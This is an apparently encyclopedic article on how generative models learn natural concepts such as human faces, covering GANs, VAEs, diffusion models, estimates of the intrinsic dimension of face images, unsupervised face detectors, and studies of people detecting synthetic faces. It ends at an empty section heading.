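# How Generative Models Learn Natural Concepts Such as Human Faces

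## What does it mean for a model to learn what a face is, and why was it expected to be hard?

A generative model is trained on examples to produce new examples of the same kind. Given tens of thousands of photographs of people, without labels or descriptions, it can learn to produce portraits of people who have never existed. A face, like a tree or a smile, is a natural concept, meaning a category that people easily recognize and have a word for, and whose members share many properties. Machine learning researchers study faces to find out why so few examples are enough, and neuroscientists compare the resulting models with brains. Since 2022, when the researcher Katja Grace raised the point, writers on AI risk have also argued about whether the ease of learning faces bears on how hard it is to learn human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been pessimistic about AI learning human values in essays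 from 2008 and 2009.

To a computer, a greyscale photograph is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, usually running from 0 for black to 255 for white. A 64-by-64-pixel picture is a list of 4,096 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 4,096-dimensional space called pixel space. Almost every point in that space looks like television static. A tiny fraction look like photographs of something, and a tiny fraction of those look like faces. A generative model learns which lists are likely by approximating the probability distribution that the training photographs came from. It can then draw new lists from that approximation. The training includes no description of eyes or noses. If the model learns to put two eyes above a nose, it is because other arrangements are rare in the training photographs.

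### Three families of model

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks with opposed goals. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares them to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns a string of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and adjusting the generator to produce images the discriminator rates as real. The generator never receives a real photograph; as the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) stresses, it learns only through its interaction with the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this setup has a single optimum, where the generator's distribution equals that of the data and the discriminator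 outputs a probability of one half for every image. But the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and in practice a generator can get stuck producing the same few images.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, learns by compressing images. An encoder reduces each image to a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training penalises the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. With that penalty alone, the model could compress faces but not invent them, because nobody would know which codes stand for plausible faces. The encoder therefore outputs a narrow distribution of possible codes for each image, and a second penalty pulls all these distributions toward one standard bell-shaped distribution. After training, the decoder can generate a new image from a code drawn from that standard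 distribution. Researchers call the space of possible codes the latent space. In a GAN, the latent space is the space of the generator's random inputs.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, someone takes a clean image $x$, adds random noise $z$ to every pixel, and adjusts the network $f$ so that its output comes as close as possible to the original:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\lVert x - f(x+z)\rVert^2$$

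The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training images and over draws of noise, from faint to overwhelming. Under heavy noise, many different faces could have produced the same noisy image, and the best guess is an average of them weighted by how probable each one is. A network can make that guess well only if it has learned which faces are probable. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) set out the link exactly in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*. Subtracting the noisy image from the network's guess and dividing by the variance of the noise gives an estimate of the score, the direction in which the noisy image should change to become more probable. To generate a face, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps, removing a little noise each time. A network that denoised perfectly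 at every noise level would have learned the exact distribution of the data, and for an imperfect network, the denoising error sets an upper bound on the error in the learned distribution.

### Drawing, detecting and editing

The claim that a model "has the concept of a face" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model generates images that look like faces. It can mean that the model detects faces, so that something inside the network responds differently depending on whether any given picture contains one. Or it can mean that the model allows editing, so that someone can change one feature, such as a smile or a pair of glasses, without changing the rest of the picture.

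A model can have one of these abilities without the others. The generator of an ordinary GAN turns a code into a picture but cannot turn a picture back into a code, so on its own it cannot tell whether a given photograph contains a face. A detector may be unable to draw anything. Editing requires more than drawing, because features that people can name must correspond to something they can find and adjust in the latent space. DCGAN, a 2015 GAN built from convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter all over the image), gave an early sign that such features might. Taking the latent code for a smiling woman, subtracting the code for a woman with a neutral expression, and adding the code for a neutral man produced a smiling man. *Generate Identity-Preserving Faces by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) used the same arithmetic to alter chosen attributes of generated faces.

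Drawing is also the easiest of the three to fake. A program that stored its training photographs and returned one at random would produce flawless faces without having learned anything about faces in general. Researchers call this reproduction of training images memorization, and they have worried about it from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the nearest training image beside their samples to show that the two differed. The opposite of memorization is generalization, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues define more strictly than making new pictures. They count a model as generalizing when the distribution it has learned no longer depends on which examples it was trained on. Researchers can check this by training two models on separate sets of photographs and comparing them. The definition deliberately leaves out accuracy, so two models could meet it by learning the same inaccurate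 distribution of faces.

### Why failure looked likely

The statistical argument that learning faces would be hard starts from the number of possible images. A 64 by 64 greyscale image has 4,096 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are $256^{4096}$, or about $10^{9864}$, different images of that size. By comparison, the observable universe has around $10^{80}$ atoms. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used in many face experiments, has a little over 200,000 images.

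A large space makes a distribution over it hard to estimate, even though nobody needs to see every image. One simple method is to divide the space into cells and count the examples in each. Even if the cells record only whether each pixel is darker or lighter than mid-grey, there are $2^{4096}$ of them, about $10^{1233}$, so 200,000 photographs leave practically all of them empty. Assuming that similar images have similar probabilities helps little. If one assumes only that the distribution does not change too abruptly, a standard result in statistics puts the worst-case error after $n$ examples at roughly $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the error then takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many examples, which for $d = 4{,}096$ is again more than $10^{1233}$. Statisticians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. It is worse for larger images, since a colour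 photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is a list of more than three million numbers.

According to Kadkhodaie and colleagues, the number of samples needed grows exponentially when the density is arbitrary, and a learner can avoid this only if something restricts the candidates in advance. In a neural network, the restriction comes from its inductive bias, which is the tendency of its design and training method to favor some solutions over others. The calculation therefore proves that a method with no preferences would fail, not that faces are unlearnable. Any method that succeeds must have preferences that happen to suit photographs of faces. Before the experiments, there was no strong reason to think that a generic network, with nothing about faces built into it, would have such preferences.

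Engineering practice supported the same conclusion. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, described the usual recipe for a face detector as a large collection of images that people had labelled as containing faces, often with a box drawn around each face. They called the need for such labels "a widely-held intuition", although their own network developed a unit that responded to faces without them. Most earlier methods for learning from unlabelled images had produced only detectors for edges and blobs. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in 2014 that the striking successes of deep learning had come from models that map an image to a label, and that deep generative models had made less of an impact because the probability calculations behind them were intractable. Both groups were presenting new results and so had some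 reason to make the earlier consensus sound firm, but the results achieved by then support their accounts.

### From 48-pixel faces to photographs

The first GAN faces were crude. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their model on the Toronto Face Database, which contained 48-by-48-pixel greyscale images, according to the review *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). They did not claim to beat existing methods. The GAN scored 2,057 on a rough estimate of the probability each model assigned to faces outside its training data, while a stack of autoencoders scored 2,110, with overlapping margins of error.

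Progress over the next few years came largely from changes in architecture. Every unit in the original generator connected to every unit in the next layer, and *Longitudinal Face Aging in the Wild* (2018) explains that this made high-resolution faces very hard to produce. Convolutional designs such as DCGAN eased that problem. In 2017, NVIDIA's Progressive GAN began with tiny images and added layers to both networks during training until it reached 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It was trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality subset of CelebA with 30,000 images, according to *T-GD* (2020).

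StyleGAN, introduced at the end of 2018 in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), kept the existing discriminator and rebuilt the generator. A small network converts 512 random numbers into a code of the same length, which sets the "style" of the image at each of 18 layers, from a coarse 4 by 4 grid up to full size. Separate random noise at each layer supplies details such as the exact placement of hairs. This design made editing much easier. Copying the coarse styles from one face to another transferred pose, face shape and eyeglasses, while copying the fine styles mainly changed the colour scheme. Image quality also improved. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, fell from 8.04 for Progressive GAN to 4.40 for StyleGAN. However, about three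 quarters of that gain came from longer training, a different loss function and other tuning of the older design.

Most of the experiments on how models learn faces use photographs from CelebA or Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), which the StyleGAN team released with its model. FFHQ holds 70,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with a wide range of ages, ethnicities and backgrounds. *CNN Detection of GAN-Generated Face Images based on Cross-Band Co-occurrences Analysis* (2020) adds that software aligned and cropped every image, and that the collection inherits Flickr's biases. The alignment affects what one can conclude, because although no one told the models what a face was, someone chose pictures that all contained one, and software put it in the same place each time. Le and colleagues had objected to earlier work on aligned faces, arguing that such a selection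 already amounts to a degree of supervision.

By 2020, StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2, produced faces that *CNN Detection of GAN-Generated Face Images* described as visually indistinguishable from real ones. Diffusion models matured around the same time and now drive many general image generators, which produce faces among many other subjects. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, note that StyleGAN2 users typically cannot request a particular kind of face, whereas users of OpenAI's ChatGPT can specify age, expression and background in words. ChatGPT users can do this because the system was trained on enormous numbers of images paired with text. The older face-only models are therefore clearer evidence of what a model can learn from photographs alone than their more capable successors.

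### How well people tell the difference

In an experiment reported by Scientific American, 315 people tried to sort real faces from GAN-generated ones and averaged 48.2 percent correct, no better than a coin toss. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that people of ordinary ability identified only 30 or 31 percent of faces from StyleGAN3, a later version of the same software, as fake. People with exceptional face-recognition skills identified 41 percent. When the team showed a real and a generated face side by side, so that a general habit of answering "real" could not affect the result, ordinary viewers picked out the fake 42 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. *Too good to be true* reports that AI faces are more average than photographed ones, which may be why people seem to find generated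 faces more real than real ones.

Studies differ widely on how well people can detect faces made by newer generators. The largest recent study, Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), also reports the highest scores. It tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026 on a mix of FFHQ photographs and portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and they scored 85.2 percent on average. Kramer and colleagues also used ChatGPT faces and FFHQ photographs, but their 110 participants scored only 43 percent and recognised a synthetic face as synthetic about one time in five.

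Several differences in procedure could account for the gap. Kim and Kim gave people four practice rounds with feedback and recruited volunteers through a shareable online game, which may have attracted keen participants. Kramer and colleagues gave no feedback. They also matched the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each generated image to those of its real counterpart. This may be the most important difference, because the cues associated with high scores in Kim and Kim's study were texture and a painting-like look. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that 172 people who saw each face for under three seconds scored 65.5 percent. Of the eight cues the researchers asked about, including symmetry and proportion, only smoothness of skin was associated with accuracy.

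Selection also matters. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran each prompt through the generator Midjourney several times and picked the most convincing pictures by hand. The study's 165 users scored 53.8 percent. Newer generators do not always produce more lifelike faces. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a study in which 169 people averaged 58.4 percent and rated faces from a diffusion model as less realistic than those from an older GAN.

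The cues suggest that viewers can recognize current generated portraits mostly by their finish, and seldom by the arrangement of the features. Some portraits do have flaws in the features, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Gray and colleagues spent about five minutes training ordinary viewers to spot such flaws, with some practice and feedback, and these viewers caught 51 percent of the StyleGAN3 fakes.

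Software can detect signs of a generated image that people miss, though not reliably. In *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces*, Ramaswamy and Chockler ran four automatic detectors on about 15,000 real and generated images. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.52, the best detector scored 0.87 and the worst 0.59. Detectors of this kind rely partly on pixel patterns that the generating process leaves behind and that are too faint for people to see. A face can therefore convince every human viewer and still consist of pixel values that a camera would be unlikely to produce.

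## How many numbers does it take to describe a face?

The curse of dimensionality depends on how many numbers can vary freely, and the pixels in a face photograph constrain one another. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, the two sides of a face roughly match, and the eyes sit above the nose. If a few dozen numbers are enough to specify a face, a model's estimation problem is much easier than the count of 4,096 pixels suggests. Published estimates of how many numbers are needed vary widely, depending on the method and on how carefully researchers aligned the photographs.

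### Eigenfaces

The oldest approach uses principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main ways in which a set of examples varies. The calculation starts with the average face, the pixel-by-pixel mean of all the training photographs. It then finds the pattern of pixel changes along which the photographs differ most from that average, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the top $K$ patterns gives an approximation of any face $x$:

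$$x \approx \mu + w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_Ku_K, \qquad w_k = u_k \cdot (x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average face and the $u_k$ are the patterns. These are the same for every face, and only the weights $w_k$ differ. To find a weight, one subtracts the average face from the photograph, multiplies the result by its pattern pixel by pixel, and adds up the products.

Suppose each picture has only four pixels, two above and two below, and the average picture is (100, 100, 140, 140). Let the main pattern be (½, ½, −½, −½), which lightens the top and darkens the bottom. A new face with pixels (112, 108, 131, 129) differs from the average by (12, 8, −9, −11), so its weight on this pattern is ½(12 + 8 + 9 + 11) = 20. The average plus 20 times the pattern is (110, 110, 130, 130), so one number reproduces all four pixels to within two grey levels. Adding a second pattern, which lightens the left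 and darkens the right, with a weight of 3 brings every pixel to within half a level.

Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, tried this on 115 photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. They found that about 40 weights, in place of 16,384 pixels, reproduced a picture cropped to the eyes and nose with an error of about 3 percent. They suggested that fewer than 100 would be enough for whole faces. This second figure is less informative than it looks, because any 115 pictures, even pictures of static, can be reproduced perfectly by combining at most 114 patterns with their average.

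For a better test, Sirovich and Kirby photographed three people outside the collection to see whether the patterns fit them. The collection consisted of smooth-skinned white men, mostly undergraduates, yet 40 patterns reproduced two women's faces with errors of 3.9 and 2.4 percent. The error was 7.8 percent for the third person, whom they deliberately photographed in poor light. Three people is a very small sample, but the patterns clearly captured something about faces beyond those in the collection.

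Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, gave the patterns their usual name, eigenfaces, after the mathematical term eigenvector. They used seven eigenfaces to tell 16 people apart by comparing the weights for each face. They also built a face detector that measured how much of an image the eigenfaces failed to reproduce. In one illustration, this error was 29.8 and 58.5 for two training faces and 5,217.4 for an image that wasn't a face.

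### Counting dimensions on a curved surface

Principal component analysis works from how the brightness of each pixel varies with that of every other pixel. It can find only flat structure, like a sheet of paper lying at an angle in a room. If someone crumples the paper, two numbers still locate any point on it, but the method will find three dimensions. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. The curve $(\sin t, \sin 2t, \dots, \sin 100t)$ lies in a 100-dimensional space, and the single number $t$ locates any point on it. A version of principal component analysis estimated its dimension as 98.

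The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the number of independent ways to move from one image to nearby ones without leaving the set. For faces, these would include opening the mouth a little or moving the light. One can estimate the number from distances between images. On a line, doubling the search distance takes in about twice as many neighbours; on a plane, about four times as many; in $d$ dimensions, $2^d$ times as many. In high dimensions, therefore, an image's nearest neighbours all lie at almost the same distance from it. If $T_j$ is the distance from an image to its $j$th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

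$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

Three neighbours at distances 8, 9 and 10 give an estimate of about 6. Neighbours at 9.5, 9.8 and 10 give about 28.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied a version of this formula, averaged over many images, to several standard collections:

| Collection | Contents | 3 neighbours | 5 | 10 | 20 |
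|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CelebA | faces | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | many kinds of object | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

All these estimates are tiny compared with the number of pixels, which for ImageNet was about 150,000. More surprisingly, with 10 or 20 neighbours, the estimate for CelebA's faces is about the same as for CIFAR-10, which mixes frogs, trucks, aeroplanes and seven other categories. So if low dimension explains why models learn faces easily, it should help them learn CIFAR-10's images nearly as much.

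The absolute numbers are also probably much too low. Pope and colleagues tested the method on pictures of a dog breed, generated by a GAN with a number of free inputs they could set. The method worked well for up to about ten inputs. Beyond that, its estimates levelled off near 30 and were almost the same for 64 inputs as for 128. They also added noise with 256 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, which made the true figure at least 256, but the estimate using five neighbours was 27.6. They attributed the shortfall to too few samples. In a space of many dimensions, even an image's nearest neighbour is far away, so the distances between neighbours provide little information about the surface close to the image.

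### Estimates from diffusion models

A trained diffusion model gives another way to count dimensions. If a noisy image lies just off the surface of plausible images, the score, which points toward more probable images, points straight back to the surface. Stanczuk and colleagues therefore add a little noise to one image many times and record the score each time. Together, the scores cover every direction that leads straight off the surface. Subtracting the number of independent directions from the number of pixels gives the surface's intrinsic dimension. The method gave 11 for a 10-dimensional sphere and 51 for a 50-dimensional one, and correctly gave 1 for the winding curve.

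Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, developed a faster method. It measures how quickly the probability density at an image falls as slightly more noise is added. The density falls faster when more directions lead off the surface, because noise spreads it in all of them. They estimated about 130 dimensions for MNIST, roughly ten times the figure from neighbour distances, and about 170 for a similar collection of clothing pictures. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, which makes sense because a 1 is much simpler. If neighbour distances understate CelebA's dimension by the same factor, a face photograph has a few hundred dimensions. This estimate is rough, since digits may be a poor guide to faces.

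The new figures are also uncertain. Kamkari and colleagues got 130 and 170 using simple, fully connected networks. When they switched to U-Nets, the convolutional networks that generate more complex images well, their automatic procedure stopped giving sensible answers, and they warn that the estimates depend strongly on the choice of network. The ranking of images from simple to complex was more reliable, and agreed well with how much each image shrinks when compressed. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) offers a way to cross-check the estimates, with a proof that the intrinsic dimension sets a lower limit on a diffusion model's training error. Neither family of estimates is settled, but the evidence that neighbour distances give too low a number is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

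Part of the disagreement may come from asking for a single number. Kamkari and colleagues found that their estimate of how many numbers describe a point on a doughnut dropped from two to one as they raised the noise level, much as a doughnut looks like a thin ring from far enough away. *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (2024) describes a related effect in networks trained on CelebA and other collections. At intermediate noise levels the directions of variation separate into several groups, and the whole surface shows up only at low noise. For a face, a few dozen numbers might describe the pose, lighting and main features, while strands of hair and skin texture need many more.

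### What lining up the photographs removes

Sirovich and Kirby cropped and aligned their pictures by eye, a job that software later did for CelebA and FFHQ. They used a cross-hair on a video monitor to put the pupils and the line of symmetry in the same place in every picture, adjusted the camera until all the faces had the same width, and rescaled the brightness using a patch on each cheek. Some of the simplicity they measured therefore came from how they prepared the pictures. Cropping alone reduced the number of patterns needed for the same error. Whole faces needed the most, faces without hair or background needed fewer, and pictures of just the eyes and nose needed the fewest.

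Turk and Pentland measured how much accuracy falls when faces no longer line up. They photographed their 16 subjects with three head sizes, three head tilts and three kinds of lighting, and trained the system on one picture of each person under one set of conditions. It identified 96 percent of pictures correctly when only the lighting changed, 85 percent when the tilt changed, and 64 percent when the size changed. A change of size moves the eyes and mouth onto different pixels, so a given pixel no longer shows the same part of the face.

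Weighted sums of images represent movement poorly. Averaging a face with a copy of itself shifted sideways produces a ghostly picture with four eyes, and a linear method needs many patterns to approximate a shift that a single number describes. Aligning the faces should therefore greatly reduce the number of eigenfaces needed but barely change the intrinsic dimension, because the position, size and tilt of a face in the frame add only four numbers.

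Pope and colleagues ran a test of this kind on images of letters in different typefaces. Adding random scaling, shifts, rotation and shear raised the estimated dimension from 3.2 to 9.4 when the estimate used five neighbours. Classifiers generally needed more training images as the number of transformations grew, though six extra dimensions would be a small addition to a collection that already has dozens or hundreds. Cropping probably removes more dimensions from face photographs than alignment does, because the background of an uncropped picture can contain anything.

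*The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017), a study of macaque monkeys, recorded differences in position instead of removing them. Chang and Tsao marked 58 landmarks by hand on each of 200 photographs of faces to describe each face's shape. They then warped every photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, leaving a description of appearance without shape. They applied principal component analysis to each description and kept the top 25 patterns from each, which gave a space of 50 axes in which every point is a face.

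Chang and Tsao showed 2,000 faces from this space to two monkeys while recording from 205 cells in brain regions that respond to faces. Each cell's firing rate rose roughly linearly along one direction in the space, and changes at right angles to that direction had little effect. Because the responses were this simple, Chang and Tsao could use linear regression to estimate a face's 50 coordinates from the cells' firing. They could then pick the right face out of 40 about 75 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

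The study shows that a linear description using about 50 numbers captures much of what these cells respond to, once landmarks are used to account for the positions of facial features. It does not show that a monkey's brain describes faces with 50 numbers, because the experimenters chose that number. In a commentary on the study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) rejected the claim that it had "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. They pointed out that earlier researchers had already proposed that many neurons jointly represent a face, and they called the alternative, one neuron per face, a straw man.

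More recent recordings suggest that a face cell's axis changes as the animal looks, though the code may be close to linear at each moment. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), Shi, Bi and colleagues, including Tsao, found that face cells first respond along an axis that separates faces from other objects. About 100 milliseconds after a face appears, they switch to axes that separate one face from another. In one region, 62 percent of the cells clearly reversed direction along the main axes.

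### Why a low dimension is not enough

Fewer dimensions make learning easier. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to separate two dog breeds in images that a GAN generated from 16 to 128 free inputs. With more inputs, the classifiers needed more training images to reach the same accuracy. Resizing the images, from 16 pixels on a side up to 256, made almost no difference. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) reports a similar result for generation. Diffusion models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 images produced consistently better samples when the data had 10 dimensions than when it had 100, with the same pixel size.

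A learner that assumes only that probabilities change gradually would still fail on faces, unless the lowest estimate of their intrinsic dimension is right. For data on a well-behaved surface, the intrinsic dimension can replace $d$ in $2^{d+2}$, the worst-case multiplier for the number of examples needed to halve the error. At CelebA's lowest estimate of 9, the multiplier is about 2,000. At 26 it is 268 million, and at 130 it has 40 digits. CelebA has only about 200,000 photographs.

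A surface with few dimensions can also be so tangled that learning from it is hard. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, constructed one-dimensional curves that pass near exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube without bending too sharply. They proved that learning even a simple neural network's outputs along such a curve can take exponentially many steps for a broad class of methods, including the usual ways of training networks. Learning becomes feasible if the surface is compact enough that a moderate number of samples leaves almost every point close to an example, because a learner can then fill in the gaps. The researchers suspect that real images fall somewhere between these cases, with a dimension that varies from place to place.

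Their theorem is about predicting values on a surface rather than generating new points on it, but tangling is a problem for generative models too, because it is hard to tell from two neighbouring examples where the curve runs between them. Aligned faces seem to be much less tangled. Forty fixed patterns could not have fitted strangers' faces as well as they did unless cropped, aligned faces lay close to a flat surface, at least in their broad features. Lining up the eyes removed four dimensions, but it probably helped the models more by flattening the surface that remained.

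## Can a network find faces without being told about them?

The eigenface and GAN experiments all began with pictures chosen because they showed faces. A harder test is to train a network on unlabeled pictures of all kinds, only some of which include faces, and then check whether any part of the network responds to faces. Le and colleagues ran this test in 2012 with one of the largest networks then in existence. They were partly interested in infants, because if a network could do this, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward.

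### Ten million video frames

Le and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and shrank it to 200 by 200 pixels. Their network was an autoencoder, which learns by rebuilding its input, and it had about a billion adjustable connections. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

The network's nine layers were three copies of a three-layer stage. The first layer of a stage applies filters, each of which computes a weighted sum over a small patch of its input. The second pools the outputs of neighbouring filters, so that the result changes little when a pattern shifts slightly. The third adjusts each output for the contrast around it. Unlike a convolutional network, this one learned separate filters for each location in the image. Each stage learned by minimising

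$$\sum_i \Big( \lVert W_2W_1^{T}x_i - x_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j \sqrt{\epsilon + H_j(W_1^{T}x_i)^2}\,\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the stage's input for training image $i$, $W_1$ holds the filters, and $W_2$ rebuilds the input from their outputs. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt input. In the second term, $H_j$ adds up the squared outputs of the $j$th group of neighbouring filters, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Two filters with outputs of 3 and 4 add 5 to the sum if they share a group, because $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, but 7 if they don't. Although neither term refers to faces, training favours describing each image with few active groups and encourages filters within a group to respond to related patterns.

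To look for a face detector, Le and colleagues ran the trained network on 13,026 unaligned photographs of faces and about 24,000 pictures of other things. They treated each unit, meaning a single number computed inside the network, as a possible detector. For each one they tried 20 cut-off values and kept the most accurate. They then compared the best unit with several alternatives:

| Method of classifying the image | Accuracy |
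|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training on frames without detected faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit without the contrast layers | 78.5% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

The search used labelled faces, and picking the best of many units on the same images used to score them favours lucky ones. This effect was small in the untrained network, which had the same design and went through the same search. Its best unit beat always answering "no face" by only about two points. The first-layer result also rules out the possibility that the detector was just a good edge or blob filter of the kind earlier methods had produced.

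The researchers also tested linear filters, which were patches cut from the training images and compared with every test image pixel by pixel. Some of these patches were presumably faces. The best unit did better than the filters, so it must have done more than match a fixed template of light and dark. But matching a fixed template was enough for more than half of the improvement from 64.8 to 81.7 percent, so a good part of the test was easy.

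To get the 72.5 percent result, Le and colleagues used standard face-detection software to remove every training frame in which it found a face, then trained the network again. The drop is evidence that a large network trained on assorted video would not develop an equally good face unit from other objects alone. But faces did not need to be common. The software found one in fewer than 3 percent of 100,000 small patches sampled from the frames. Each patch covered only about an eleventh of a frame, so the share of frames containing a face was probably higher, and even one frame in a hundred would have supplied 100,000 examples.

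Le and colleagues also computed the unit's optimal stimulus, the image that makes its output as large as possible. They adjusted the pixels step by step, holding the image's overall strength fixed so that they could not raise the output just by making the picture brighter. The result was recognisably a face. In small tests, the unit kept responding when they moved or resized ten faces, and when another ten were turned to one side. Other units detected cat faces with about 75 percent accuracy and human bodies with about 77 percent, compared with 67 to 68 percent for the best linear filters.

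Newer methods for learning without labels lead to similar units. Janini (2025) tested one such model on images that produce well-known effects in the brain's face area and found many of the same effects in the model's face-selective features.

### Networks trained without faces

Le and colleagues' control suggests that a network needs faces in its training data to develop a good face detector. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed faces much more thoroughly and came to a different conclusion. They started with ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures of objects. Software and two human raters looked for faces of people or other primates, including those in cartoons and artwork, and the researchers discarded any picture that either rater flagged. They also dropped categories that had too few pictures left. They then trained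 AlexNet, a convolutional network, on the remaining 662,619 pictures to name 736 kinds of object.

Next, the researchers replaced the face-deprived network's last layers with a new classifier and trained it to sort pictures into 204 kinds of object plus faces, with 70 examples of each. It recognised 86.5 percent of new faces as faces, compared with 93.9 percent for an ordinary AlexNet. In a separate test, they trained a classifier to tell 133 people apart. The face-deprived network scored 69.3 percent and the ordinary one 65.9 percent, while guessing would score less than 1 percent. A deeper network, ResNet-18, gave similar results.

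So features learned from dogs, furniture and vehicles were nearly as useful for faces as features learned with faces included. But the new classifiers were large and did train on faces. The first of their two layers had about 177 million connections, and the classifier for identifying people learned from 250 photographs of each person. The experiment shows that object features keep the information needed to recognise faces, but not that a network can recognise faces without any examples.

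Xu and colleagues also looked for face-selective channels, meaning filters whose average output was reliably higher for faces than for any other category. The ordinary AlexNet had four. The deprived one had two, and retraining it five times from new random starting points gave one or two each time. The deprived network's channels were much less selective, responding to faces only 1.29 times as strongly as to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times for the ordinary network. They also responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, whereas the ordinary network's channels responded more to upright ones. The ordinary network had trained on nearly twice as many pictures, so the lack of faces in the deprived network's training may not be the only reason for these differences.

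Monkeys raised without seeing faces show a partly similar pattern. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques whose keepers wore masks for the animals' first year. Brain scans then found no face regions, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in the usual places. But Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which face-deprived monkeys could still tell faces from objects and from one another. In both the monkeys and the network, the lack of exposure reduced specialisation for faces more than the ability to distinguish them.

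Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, did far less retraining. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained on about 13,000 photographs each of faces and objects. They then tested the network for the inversion effect, in which people find upside-down faces disproportionately hard to recognise, and for pareidolia, in which people see faces in things such as plug sockets and clouds.

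Zhao and colleagues first used networks pretrained on ImageNet, which they assumed contained no visible human faces because its maintainers had blurred them. But Xu and colleagues had used pretrained networks from the same software library as their example of training *with* faces. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their second experiment by having eight assistants remove every image of a person from Caltech-256, a smaller collection of object pictures. For one version, the assistants also removed images of animals, because animals have eyes and mouths too.

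After training on the animal-free version, four of five networks still showed an inversion effect. The pareidolia effect was weaker. All five networks gave a higher average probability of "face" to the face-like objects than to ordinary ones, but by only 2 to 11 percentage points, and in two networks the difference was not statistically significant. The networks were also poor detectors, giving ordinary objects an average 24 to 41 percent probability of being a face, compared with 5 to 7 percent for the ImageNet networks. The smaller training collection, which shrank further when the animals were removed, may explain much of this.

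The inversion effect may also have come from the last layer, since its training photographs were mostly upright. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, measured how the effect grows with exposure. They trained 1,224 networks on sets of photographs ranging from a couple to 300,000, and tested whether each network could tell if two new photographs showed the same person. The score was the chance that a network rated a same-person pair as more alike than a different-person pair. Turning the faces upside down lowered this score by 0.018 for networks trained on hundreds of images and by 0.18 for those trained on tens of thousands. The gap widened almost entirely because the networks got better at upright faces. Zhao and colleagues measured detection instead of identification, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but 13,000 upright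 faces is far more than an inversion effect seems to require.

### Networks with no training at all

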